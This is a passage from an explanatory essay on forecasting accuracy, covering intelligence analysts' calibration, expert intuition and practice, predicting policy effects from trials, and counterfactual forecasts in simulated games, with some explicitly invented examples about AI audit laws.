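Intelligence analysts can read secret reports, as insiders can, but they study foreign governments from the outside. The best evidence on their accuracy is a Canadian study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports, so scoring the forecasts did not require interpreting words such as "likely".

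The forecasts were very good. On the 0-to-1 scale, the Brier score splits up as follows:

Brier score = 0.240 (uncertainty) + 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) = 0.074

Perfect discrimination would have scored 0.240, so the analysts achieved 76% of the maximum, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's main study. On another measure of discrimination, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting, the analysts scored 0.94. Senior analysts did better than junior ones (0.95 against 0.91), whereas experience made no difference among Tetlock's experts.

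The analysts were also underconfident, and would have been better calibrated if they had moved most of their forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Mandel and Barnes tried this by changing 75% to 90%, 90% to 100%, and so on, which cut the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it. The correction is also risky because the log score gives an infinite penalty if even one event forecast as impossible happens.

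Several differences may explain why these analysts did so much better than Tetlock's experts. Their forecasts mostly looked no more than about a year ahead. Managers reviewed each forecast, often after colleagues had commented, and the analysts had to defend it. Tetlock's experts were anonymous. The forecasts also came from the analysts' own reports instead of a fixed list of questions. Some were probably easy, such as the forecast that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. A rule that always predicts "no change" would have got that right too, and the study doesn't report how such a rule would have scored overall.

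Easy questions don't fully explain the analysts' results, because their discrimination score was still 0.91 on the forecasts that other experts rated as harder. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) scored another 2,013 forecasts, this time converting words such as "likely" into numbers. They again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence.

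American estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons started badly. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored 199 judgments that US intelligence agencies made between 1957 and 1966, and found that close to 80% were correct. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* shows how much they improved:

| Probability given | How often true, 1957–58 | How often true, 1960–66 |
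|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

The agencies' predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons were right 44% of the time in the first period and 84% in the second, so they didn't improve just by making fewer such predictions. Miller found that the countries had not become easier to judge, and that estimates for the same countries improved, including West Germany, Japan and Sweden. New spy satellites are an unlikely explanation, because they mostly watched other countries.

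Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. That is plausible, but most of the improvement came by 1960. Because the standard forecast covered ten years, analysts could not yet have seen most of the 1957 forecasts fail outright. They must have learned from earlier signs, such as a country's failure to start a weapons program.

The third study suggests poorer performance but is harder to interpret. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Events with an implied chance of around 70% happened 33% of the time, and events at around 30% happened 3% of the time. As the readers understood them, the reports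 made events sound too likely, which made the forecasts around 70% overconfident and those around 30% underconfident.

The study may have partly measured its readers' opinions rather than the content of the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, points out that the readers gave their own forecasts before estimating the probabilities each report implied, and that the two sets of numbers were strongly correlated (0.52). On about a quarter of the questions with more than one reader, the implied probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. A report this open to interpretation gives a policymaker little to act on, even if its author had an accurate forecast in mind.

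The prediction market, in which intelligence staff traded points on the same 99 questions, was more accurate than the implied forecasts. But according to Mandel, the readers' own initial forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with a Brier score of 0.194 compared with the market's 0.188.

The three studies show that insiders can forecast well, but not that they would beat a statistical model, because none made that comparison. The Canadian success also came from forecasts that an organization had reviewed. The national security officials whom Friedman surveyed answered alone and by intuition, and only 58% of the statements they called 90% likely were true. The two groups answered different questions, but the contrast is a reason to trust an agency's reviewed forecasts more than an official's first reaction.

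### Putting insiders' knowledge into a model

Bueno de Mesquita, who doubted that knowing facts was enough to predict politics, uses insiders as a source of data for his models. The insiders report what outcome each player in a negotiation wants, how much influence the player has, and how much the player cares about the issue. A computer then calculates the result.

Suppose three governments are negotiating how many months companies will get to comply with a new rule:

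| Government | Months wanted | Influence | Interest | Weight (influence × interest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| C | 24 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |

A simple forecast is the weighted average, (30 × 6 + 30 × 12 + 40 × 24) / 100 = 15 months. Another is the weighted median, 12 months, which has no more than half of the total weight on either side. Bueno de Mesquita's original model started from positions like these and simulated rounds of bargaining. In each round, players decided whether to challenge one another, and weaker players might concede. If A pressed B into accepting six months, the weighted median would fall to six.

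*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by the political scientist Robert Thomson and colleagues, tested models on 162 disputed issues in EU decisions. Experts on the negotiations supplied each participant's position, influence and level of interest. Models that simply predicted a compromise, such as the weighted average, did better than a version of Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model. As with Dawes's equal weights, people supplied useful information and a very simple formula combined it well.

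Bueno de Mesquita replied with a revised model in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), reporting that it beat its rivals in most tests on European Union data. He found that it did best on issues where the players could coerce one another, as his theory assumes. That may be a limit on where the theory applies, but it could become an excuse for failures unless someone classifies the issues beforehand. He also tested the revised model after the outcomes were known to him. The neutral contest that Gardner and Tetlock proposed would be more convincing.

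All these models depend on the insiders being right about who wants what. An insider who already knows how a negotiation ended may remember the winners as more powerful than they seemed at the time, which would make any model look better than it is.

### When insiders add value

An insider's clearest advantage is private information, as when a governor's staff tell a lobbyist about a coming veto. The former clerks in the Supreme Court study knew how the Court worked, but they didn't know how the justices would vote.

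The invented rule for state AI bills can show how much private information helps. It gave 100 bills a 55% chance each and scored 0.2475. Suppose a lobbyist learns of 15 vetoes in advance and gives those bills no chance. The other 85 then pass about 65% of the time, and forecasting that rate for them brings the overall score down to 0.194, a large improvement. But if three of the 15 tips are wrong and those bills pass, the score is 0.232, so private information helps much less when the insider can't tell a firm decision from a rumor.

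The evidence that insiders predict better at short horizons is weaker than one might expect, given that more signs of a decision appear as it approaches. The Canadian analysts discriminated equally well on forecasts of less than six months and on longer ones, though few of the longer ones went much beyond a year. The American nuclear estimates of the 1960s did well with a ten-year window. Being close to the decision probably helps most when it brings new information, as oral argument did for the FantasySCOTUS players.

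Insiders can learn from repeated decisions, but those decisions also provide data for a model, and the Supreme Court model made better use of past cases than the professors did. A model would have hardly any comparable cases for predicting the first court ruling on a new frontier AI law. An adviser who has studied the law's wording may then have an advantage like the one the professors had on questions of procedure, although the professors could also draw on many earlier rulings.

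## The conditions under which intuition becomes reliable

The Canadian intelligence analysts and the law professors both had long experience, but the analysts forecast well and the professors did worse than a crude model. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years trying to explain why experience produces skill in some kinds of work and only confidence in others. They expected to disagree, because Klein had mostly studied the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman its failures. Their 2009 paper, subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", instead presented a shared theory.

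### Firefighters, nurses and officer candidates

In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied how firefighting commanders make decisions under time pressure. They expected commanders to compare two options, but most considered only one. The commanders recognized the kind of fire they were facing, thought of a plan that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they looked for another only if they couldn't fix the first.

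Other researchers in the same tradition interviewed nurses in newborn intensive care. The nurses could tell when a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. By asking about particular babies, the researchers identified the signs the nurses were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program.

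These studies use a looser standard of skill than a Brier score. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking colleagues who is good at the job. Someone who does better than every novice could meet that standard and still do worse than a formula.

Kahneman's skepticism grew out of his own misplaced confidence in his assessments of Israeli officer candidates. He called such unjustified confidence the "illusion of validity". Both the people assessing candidates and the nurses assessing newborns had strong feelings about what they saw, so the strength of the feeling can't explain why only the nurses were right.

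### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this view, a nurse notices that a baby is ill much as she notices that a friend looks tired. Something in the situation reminds her of earlier cases, and her memory of them contains the answer.

Simon's evidence came from chess. He and William Chase estimated that masters can recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a test in which players saw a board briefly and then tried to recall it. Masters remembered more than novices when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Their advantage therefore came from knowledge of chess rather than better general memory.

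If skilled intuition is recognition, it can develop only under certain conditions. The argument goes like this:

1. A skilled intuition is the recognition of a pattern that the person has learned.
2. A person can learn a pattern only if there is one, which means that something they can observe must reliably indicate what is true or what will happen.
3. Learning the pattern takes enough practice, with quick and clear feedback.
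4. So if the valid cues or the practice are missing, an intuition that turns out to be right was lucky.

Kahneman and Klein call an environment with reliable cues a "high-validity" environment. A burning building probably shows some signs before it collapses, even if nobody has listed them. But if public information showed that a stock's price was about to rise, investors would already have bought the stock and pushed the price up. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust an experienced fire commander's feeling about a building more than a trader's feeling about a stock.

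Some of the disagreement about intuition is only about what the word means. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *We know more than we can tell*, defines an intuition as a feeling that is based on long experience, comes to mind quickly and has an unconscious rationale. This definition excludes a beginner's hunches, so it makes intuition look more trustworthy. But it doesn't much help someone decide whether to act on a feeling, because a hunch and a skilled judgment can feel the same.

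### Chance, unfamiliar situations and misleading feedback

Kahneman and Klein count poker as an environment of high validity, although nobody can know the next card. A good player recognizes favorable bets, and these pay off over time. A player who makes even-money bets with a 55% chance of winning will still lose 45% of them, and after 100 bets will be ahead only about 82% of the time. People can therefore develop skill despite chance, but they need many more repetitions to learn which of their judgments were good.

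An experienced person can lack the practice a particular situation requires. A fire commander who learned the job on ordinary fires may not know the warning signs in a skyscraper where the heat shielding around the supports has unexpectedly been damaged. The signs may well exist, but the commander has had no chance to learn them. Klein stresses that real experts can often tell when a situation is unfamiliar, as when a doctor realizes that a patient's symptoms fit no known category and starts a deliberate search for the diagnosis.

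Skill can disappear even when the underlying problem stays the same. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a task with the same logic as one they were good at, but without the familiar context. The experts did far worse, apparently because they had learned to respond to particular cues without learning the principle behind them.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew attention to a worse problem, misleading feedback. His best-known example is a doctor at Roosevelt Hospital in New York in 1905. According to Thomas (1980), in *The Right Track*, the doctor was famous for diagnosing typhoid in its earliest stages by feeling patients' tongues. His diagnoses turned out to be right a week or so later, but he was giving patients the disease because he didn't wash his hands between them. Plenty of practice and fast feedback made him more confident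 in a method that killed people.

Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls an environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and timely, and "wicked" if its feedback is misleading or absent. People don't improve without feedback, but misleading feedback may make them worse. Hogarth gives the example of smiling at an acquaintance who smiles back. You may conclude that they like you, although they might not have smiled if you hadn't.

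Thomas was retelling a story from before he was born, when his father was an intern at the hospital, so the typhoid doctor is better as an illustration than as evidence. Larrick and Feiler describe stronger evidence from their own experiments on retail. A shop manager learns exactly how much customers wanted when stock is left over, but when it sells out, learns only that they wanted more than the shop had. People who learn from such records come to underestimate demand, even when they know the principles of managing stock and have a financial incentive to be accurate.

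Hogarth and two colleagues later revised the distinction. In their paper's abstract, which the software engineer Brooker (2019) quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, they separate the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they have learned, and call an environment kind if the two match. This revision covers the skyscraper fire as well as the shop, because the commander's earlier fires had given accurate feedback about a different kind of building.

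### Fractionated expertise

Long before Kahneman and Klein's paper, psychologists had noticed that experts do well in some professions and badly in others. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists. Those who studied thinking and memory had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter doesn't change. Kahneman and Klein summarize his lists:

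| Good performance | Poor performance | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, insurance analysts, and judges of livestock, soil and grain | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau found that experts did better when outcomes were predictable, when they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and when the things they judged did not change. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) also uses features of the task to explain why experts are more skilled in some professions than in others.

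Kahneman and Klein think that people in most professions have real skill in some of their tasks and none in others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good at checking the money that customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They can check a debt against records, but they get no feedback on a fraud that nobody discovers. Bonner (1990) found that experienced auditors did better because of their knowledge of the specific task, which helped them choose the relevant cues and decide how much weight to give each one. If so, years spent on one kind of audit may not help much with another.

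Even a small change in the task can affect experts' accuracy. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Larrick and Feiler point out that financial analysts can estimate what a company's shares are worth by comparing its earnings with those of other companies, but can hardly ever predict whether the price will rise. The analysts know the same facts in both cases, but other investors have already used those facts in setting the price.

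Shanteau's lists are therefore too coarse to settle whether to trust a particular person. Intelligence analysts are on the list of poor performers, but the Canadian analysts did very well on forecasts that mostly looked no more than about a year ahead. Kahneman thinks fractionated expertise is one source of the illusion of validity. An analyst who becomes confident through frequent feedback on short-term judgments may feel just as sure about long-term ones, for which feedback is late, rare and ambiguous. An adviser on AI could likewise be good at predicting votes but have no skill at predicting a law's effects.

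### Confidence and accuracy

People can't easily tell whether their own intuitions come from skill. Larrick and Feiler say that people who feel 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Klein explain this by saying that confidence depends more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is. Several weak reports that agree can be very persuasive, even if they all repeat the same rumor.

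One example is a student called Julie, who is about to graduate from college and could read fluently at the age of four. Most people asked to guess her college grades immediately think of grades as impressive as her early reading. Suppose she was two standard deviations above average at reading, ahead of about 98% of children, and that the correlation between early reading and college grades is 0.3. The best guess would then put her grades 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 73% of students. The intuitive answer is far too high because people have replaced a hard question about her grades with an easy one about her reading.

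However, confidence is sometimes a good guide. When weather forecasters in one study said there was a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses have also been very well calibrated. They all make many similar judgments and soon find out whether they were right, so they can learn how much to trust their own feelings. Kahneman and Klein add that engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to judge matters outside their competence.

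A listener usually doesn't know whether an expert's confidence comes from this kind of training, so Kahneman and Klein recommend asking how predictable the environment is and what opportunity the expert had to learn it, instead of how sure the expert feels. In a later interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said people should never simply act on a gut feeling, but should treat it as one piece of information and check it. Kahneman made an exception for decisions under time pressure, when there may be nothing else to go on.

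In the interview, Klein and Kahneman still disagreed about when to trust intuition. Klein thought most business decisions, though not made in high-validity environments, have enough structure to make executives' intuitions worth hearing. Kahneman was warier when a problem was unique or nearly so. The theory can't settle this because it doesn't specify how much validity is enough. Many policy decisions probably have a similar, intermediate level of validity.

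### Whether long-range politics is unpredictable

Kahneman and Klein call long-range political forecasting "simply impossible" and treat it as a roughly zero-validity environment, like picking stocks. Their main reason is that Tetlock's experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Tetlock's specialists did no better than professionals from other fields, but, as Collins notes, the experts beat the real novices, who were Berkeley undergraduates. Formal models did better still, so the outcomes must have been at least partly predictable. Most of the outcomes became known within five years, so this is weaker evidence about longer periods. But in Tetlock's 25-year forecasts, specialists did better than others on nuclear weapons, though not on borders. The predictability of politics seems to depend on the subject as well as the length of the forecast.

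According to Kahneman and Klein's theory, experts can fail either because there are no valid cues or because they never got the feedback they needed to learn them. Before Tetlock, few political experts had anyone scoring their forecasts, so we can't tell from their failure which explanation is right.

Kahneman and Klein support their view by imagining that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been born a girl. The twentieth century would have gone differently, but nobody could say how. This is a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts of a whole century, but a weaker reason to doubt a narrower long-range forecast, such as that Sweden won't build a nuclear weapon.

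Inferring validity from experts' results also risks making the theory impossible to refute, because every success would be attributed to a valid environment and every failure to an invalid one. To avoid this, researchers need to measure predictability separately. Larrick and Feiler describe one approach, which is to test how well all the available cues together predict the outcome. This can still underestimate predictability if an important cue is missing from the data. For example, a formula based only on the textbook signs of infection would have left out some of what the nurses noticed.

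Baseball scouts are a difficult case for the theory. Statistics turned out to predict players' success, and Kahneman and Klein say the scouts had ample opportunity to learn. Yet many ignored important information and paid too much attention to whether a player looked like an athlete. This may be because a club sees little of the later careers of players it turns down, so its scouts rarely learn which of them they should have signed. If that isn't the reason, then valid cues and long practice, though necessary for skill, don't guarantee it.

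### Reasoning and second-hand practice

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and a person may still be able to work out the answer when those conditions aren't met. They describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price of the ball that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. About half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT got this wrong, although all of them could have done the arithmetic.

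In 1969, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, how many people various experiments would need. Many chose badly because they relied on intuition instead of rules they knew well. Kahneman and Tversky advised calculating the number. This suggests that a policy adviser with no reliable intuition about a law might still be able to work out some of its effects, such as how many companies it covers.

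Reasoning can also fail, because people can use the wrong rule or make a slip. Hogarth imagines a shopper whose groceries usually cost about $100. The clerk misplaces a decimal point and announces a total of $2,376.53. The shopper's rough impression of how full the cart is could never produce the exact bill, but it is enough to catch the mistake. An experienced official's unease about a careful cost estimate may likewise be a reason to recheck the calculation.

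People can also get some practice without living through every case. Kahneman and Klein say the fire commanders had learned partly from fires they had imagined or discussed with colleagues. Larrick and Feiler argue that most expertise builds on what other people have learned. Medical students study the results of thousands of earlier cases before they treat patients under supervision, and pilots use simulators to practice for emergencies they may never face.

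Learning from simulated or second-hand experience works only if something corrects the learner's mistakes. A flight simulator is built on knowledge of how aircraft behave, so a wrong move has realistic consequences. A person who only imagines what a government might do gets no such correction and may rehearse beliefs they already had. In Tetlock's scenario exercise, imagining more possibilities made the foxes less accurate. Second-hand knowledge can also be wrong. Larrick and Feiler note that for centuries doctors taught one another to bleed patients.

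### Later evidence on practice and predictability

If Kahneman and Klein are right, practice should improve performance more in predictable environments than in unpredictable ones. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested this by combining 88 studies with about 11,000 participants. They measured how much of the difference in people's performance was associated with how much they had practiced:

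| Predictability of the task | Example | Variation explained by practice |
|---|---|---|
| High | Running | 24% |
| Moderate | Fencing | 12% |
| Low | Handling an aviation emergency | 4% |

The theory predicts this pattern. The researchers published a *Corrigendum* in 2018, so the figures are best treated as approximate. They defined predictability by how much a situation can change while a person is acting, which isn't the same as having valid cues. The studies mostly covered sports, music, games and education. For professions, practice explained less than 1% of the variation, but that figure is based on only seven results from 321 people.

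The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who developed the idea of deliberate practice, thought the analysis had counted too many activities as practice. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, he reports that under a stricter definition, and after a correction for measurement error, practice explains over 50% of the variation in performance. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald reply in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* that practice still explains less than half of the variation in most analyses. Ericsson's definition covers only structured activities that someone has designed to improve performance, so an official's ordinary years on the job would mostly not count.

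## Predicting events compared with predicting what a policy will do

Most of the evidence so far concerns forecasts of events, such as elections, court rulings and wars. Choosing between policies is a different task, so people who predict events poorly don't necessarily judge policies poorly.

### How a poor forecaster can choose well

Suppose a legislator has time to introduce only one of two draft bills on AI audits. Draft A requires outside auditors, and Draft B lets companies audit themselves. The invented figures below compare the truth with an adviser's beliefs. A draft's average benefit is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of serious incidents it would prevent.

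| | Chance of passing | Incidents prevented per year if passed | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A, truth | 12% | 6 | 0.72 |
| Draft B, truth | 12% | 2 | 0.24 |
| Draft A, adviser's view | 40% | 10 | 4.0 |
| Draft B, adviser's view | 40% | 5 | 2.0 |

The adviser is right only about which draft to choose. Overrating both drafts' chances by the same amount doesn't change which one is better. A rival who knew that each had exactly a 12% chance would get a better Brier score, but that knowledge alone wouldn't help the rival choose between them.

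Forecasting whether a bill will pass matters when the options have different chances of passing. If Draft A had a 5% chance and Draft B a 20% chance, their average benefits would be 0.3 and 0.4, so B would be the better bill to introduce. An adviser who thought they were equally likely to pass would wrongly choose A, even knowing exactly what each would do.

Ranking policy options requires a conditional forecast for each one, but only the chosen option's result can be observed. Even an accurate forecast about places that pass a law can be misleading about the law's effect. Suppose audits cut incidents by a fifth. Each state with many AI companies has 50 incidents a year without audits and 40 with them, while each other state has 10 without audits. If only the first group passes audit laws, a forecast that states with the laws will average four times as many incidents as states without them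 will be exactly right. A legislator who opposed audits because of that forecast would be making a mistake, since audits reduced incidents in the states that required them.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a forecasting test set in a computer game, use standard notation for the difference:

- P(Y) is the chance of an outcome Y, such as a rise in incidents.
- P(Y | X) is the chance of Y in cases where X happens, for whatever reason.
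- P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if someone steps in and makes X happen.

Choosing a policy requires predicting what the policy will cause. Hanson's proposal to score only the conditional forecasts whose conditions came true would measure how well people predict what happens when a law passes, which can differ from what the law causes because legislators don't pass laws at random.

Randomized trials avoid the problem. Researchers assign people by lottery to different versions of a policy, so the groups are alike on average and any large difference in their results is probably due to the policy. If experts predict the results beforehand, researchers can score how well they judged the policy's effects.

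### Political professionals and persuasive messages

Campaign staff constantly choose between messages, and they can't tell from an election result which message helped. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they choose, using 172 messages on 21 political issues. The messages came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). One argued for legalizing marijuana by citing a poll in which 66% of Americans supported it.

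The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to see either messages on three issues or no messages, then asked their opinions on the issues. Separately, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople predicted how persuasive the messages would be. Ninety-one percent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated how many minds the messages would change, but once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the laypeople's. Highly experienced practitioners and people who considered themselves experts on an issue did no better.

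Campaign consultants may be able to learn little from experience about which ads persuade voters. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments on 617 advertisements by Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. It tested common theories among scholars and consultants, such as that negative ads or ads with new facts are more persuasive. These theories explained very little of the difference between ads, and features that predicted success in congressional and state races in 2018 failed to do so in 2020. An experienced consultant could therefore have learned a real pattern from one election that no longer held in the next.

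The message study probably understates what practitioners know, because professionals had already chosen all 172 messages for public use. If practitioners are good at rejecting terrible messages, a test with few terrible messages will not measure that skill. In another study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioral science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did. Their forecasts correlated with the results, though every group overestimated the effects.

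Campaigns can test their messages instead of relying on intuition. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, the best strategy was often to spend more than 10% of the media budget on such tests. An adviser on AI law can rarely test a policy this way. A state could randomly vary the wording of a notice to developers, but it is unlikely to impose liability on a randomly chosen half of them.

### Predicting the results of policy trials

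Governments have run many trials of "nudges", small changes such as a reminder or a simpler letter that leave people's options and financial incentives largely unchanged. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) collected 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that design and test nudges for government agencies. The trials covered 243 nudges and more than 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points.

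The researchers also asked 237 people to predict that average. The last row of the table adds a simple rule for comparison.

| Forecasters | Median forecast (points) | Distance from the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had run no field experiments | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Nudge unit staff | 1.95 | 0.6 |
| All forecasters | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Rule: "nudges have no effect" | 0 | 1.4 |

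Only the nudge unit staff did better than the rule. A likely reason is that researchers mostly learn about nudges from journals, which gave them misleading feedback. The average effect in comparable journal trials was 8.7 percentage points, but DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without a statistically significant result had only about a one in ten chance of reaching a journal. In the 2022 version of their study, they attribute about 70% of the gap between the journals' results and the nudge units' results to this selective publication.

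The staff had seen their own units' failures, but they greatly underestimated the average effect in journals. Their median forecast was 3.3 points, compared with 6 for all forecasters and a true average of 8.7. Each group knew the trials it usually saw and too readily assumed that other trials were similar.

Experience did not clearly help people predict which nudges would work best. Each person also predicted the effects of three nudges drawn from a set of 14. The median forecasts were higher for the nudges that did better, but the relationship was not statistically significant, and it was about the same for experienced and inexperienced forecasters. With only 14 nudges, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The staff were clearly better at predicting roughly how much nudges achieve, which an official needs to know when deciding between a nudge and a more expensive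 policy. Their experience may have been much less useful for choosing between two letters.

Averaging several experts' forecasts can help with both kinds of prediction. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope had 208 academic experts forecast how 15 treatments, some involving money, would affect people's effort at a task. The average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts.

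The best evidence on ranking policies comes from Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*. In that study, 863 academic experts made 9,295 forecasts for seven randomized trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The policies included cash transfers, psychotherapy, job training and wage subsidies. Otis compared policies in 161 pairs and checked how often experts had predicted a larger effect for the one that did better:

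| Forecast | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| One expert | 65% |
| Average of 10 experts | about 82% |
| Average of 30 experts | 86% |

When Otis counted only pairs whose results differed clearly, the average forecasts of groups of 30 experts were right 92% of the time. The true margin of error is probably larger than it seems, because policies from trials that tested several appear in more than one pair, so the pairs are not fully independent.

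One of the trials compared two ways of getting Swedes vaccinated against COVID-19. A payment of about $24 raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, while information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Only 55% of individual experts ranked the two correctly, but the average forecasts of groups of ten did so 95% of the time. A majority vote among ten people who are each right 55% of the time would be right only about 62% of the time. The averages probably did better because the experts who expected payments to work better predicted a big difference, while those who expected information to work better predicted a small one, and a vote ignores the size of the predicted difference.

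Averaging doesn't help if most experts make the same mistake. Otis told a questioner that larger groups would have chosen the wrong policy more often if the experts' overall average had favored it. In all seven trials, this happened too rarely to cancel out the benefit of averaging. But all seven had many forecasters and measurable results, and a new kind of AI law might lead experts to share a wrong assumption.

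Individual experts did quite well at comparing psychotherapy with cash in Kenya, but were right only about half the time on nudges to wear masks. It seems easier to rank policies that work in different ways than to rank variations on the same idea. If so, an adviser may be able to tell whether audits would do more than a voluntary code, but still have to guess which of two audit clauses is better.

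### Counterfactual forecasts in simulated worlds

After an intelligence failure, a review may conclude that analysts would have avoided it if they had double-checked their assumptions. This is a counterfactual forecast, a claim about what would have happened in different circumstances. Agencies base their training on such claims, even though no one can run a randomized trial on history to check them. IARPA, the intelligence research agency that ran the tournament Tetlock's team won, wrote in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that there was little research on how accurate these forecasts are.

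In its FOCUS program, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, including the strategy game Civilization V. Researchers could go back in a simulation, change one action and see what followed.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports some results from one of the research teams. Participants worked in groups of three for 12 hours over six days, after training on a simulation such as the board game Stratego. They studied the record of what had happened, modeled its causes, and answered 18 questions about three hypothetical changes to those events. The researchers then tried different ways of combining the three members' forecasts.

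Giving more weight to people who were accurate about the real course of the game made the combined forecasts slightly worse, raising the error score by 0.0019. It should have helped if those people were also better at counterfactuals. Giving more weight to members their teammates were confident in also raised the error score, by 0.0034. The most successful method, which included each member's earlier forecasts as well as their final ones, improved the score by only 0.0066. These differences are tiny, and the questions about the real game may have tested careful reading more than forecasting, so this is weak evidence that the two skills are separate.

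The Ground Truth project compared prediction with policy choice more directly. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) describes how research teams studied simulated societies, then predicted outcomes and prescribed policies to reach set goals. In one round about urban life, only 4% of a Johns Hopkins University team's predictions fell within an acceptable range, but all of its prescriptions did. A University of Chicago team's prescriptions were also all within range in that round, so the policy questions may have been easy.

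The two teams competed in nine scored rounds, but they differed on both the prediction and prescription tests in only three. The team that predicted better also prescribed better in two of those rounds and prescribed worse in the third. Three rounds are far too few to measure the link between the two skills. Naugle and colleagues did find some evidence that understanding a society's causal structure affected performance.

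AI systems can now take many tests of this kind. Lee and colleagues used Freeciv, a game similar to Civilization. They copied a saved game, changed one thing and played on. In one case, they made a civilization a republic. All nine AI models forecast the changed games better when told about the change, but these questions were still much harder than ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary forecasts and 0.360 on the forced change to a republic, which is worse than always saying 50%. Its score was 0.165 when the question included an "if" that changed nothing in the game, so the conditional wording did not explain the gap. The models are older than the best systems of late 2026, and the researchers call these tests demonstrations.

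Success in a game like Freeciv may not carry over to policy. The game's computer players follow fixed rules, but a company's lawyers will look for ways around a new audit law.

### What a record on events reveals about policy judgment

A record of forecasting events is most useful when rival policies rest on beliefs that imply different forecasts. One adviser may oppose a law requiring audits because they expect it to drive small developers out of the state, while another expects few to leave. Both can forecast how many will be there in two years if the law passes. *Forecasting tournaments* argues that if one side's forecasts keep turning out better, the other side comes under pressure to reconsider. Some companies may leave for other reasons, but repeated forecasting errors should make people doubt the belief behind the forecasts.

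Many policy disputes don't produce such clear questions. Forecasts need narrow questions with definite answers to be scored, but policymakers usually care about broader ones. In the class that Edge published, Tetlock said that tournaments were still "at least two-thirds short" of guiding policy precisely with evidence.

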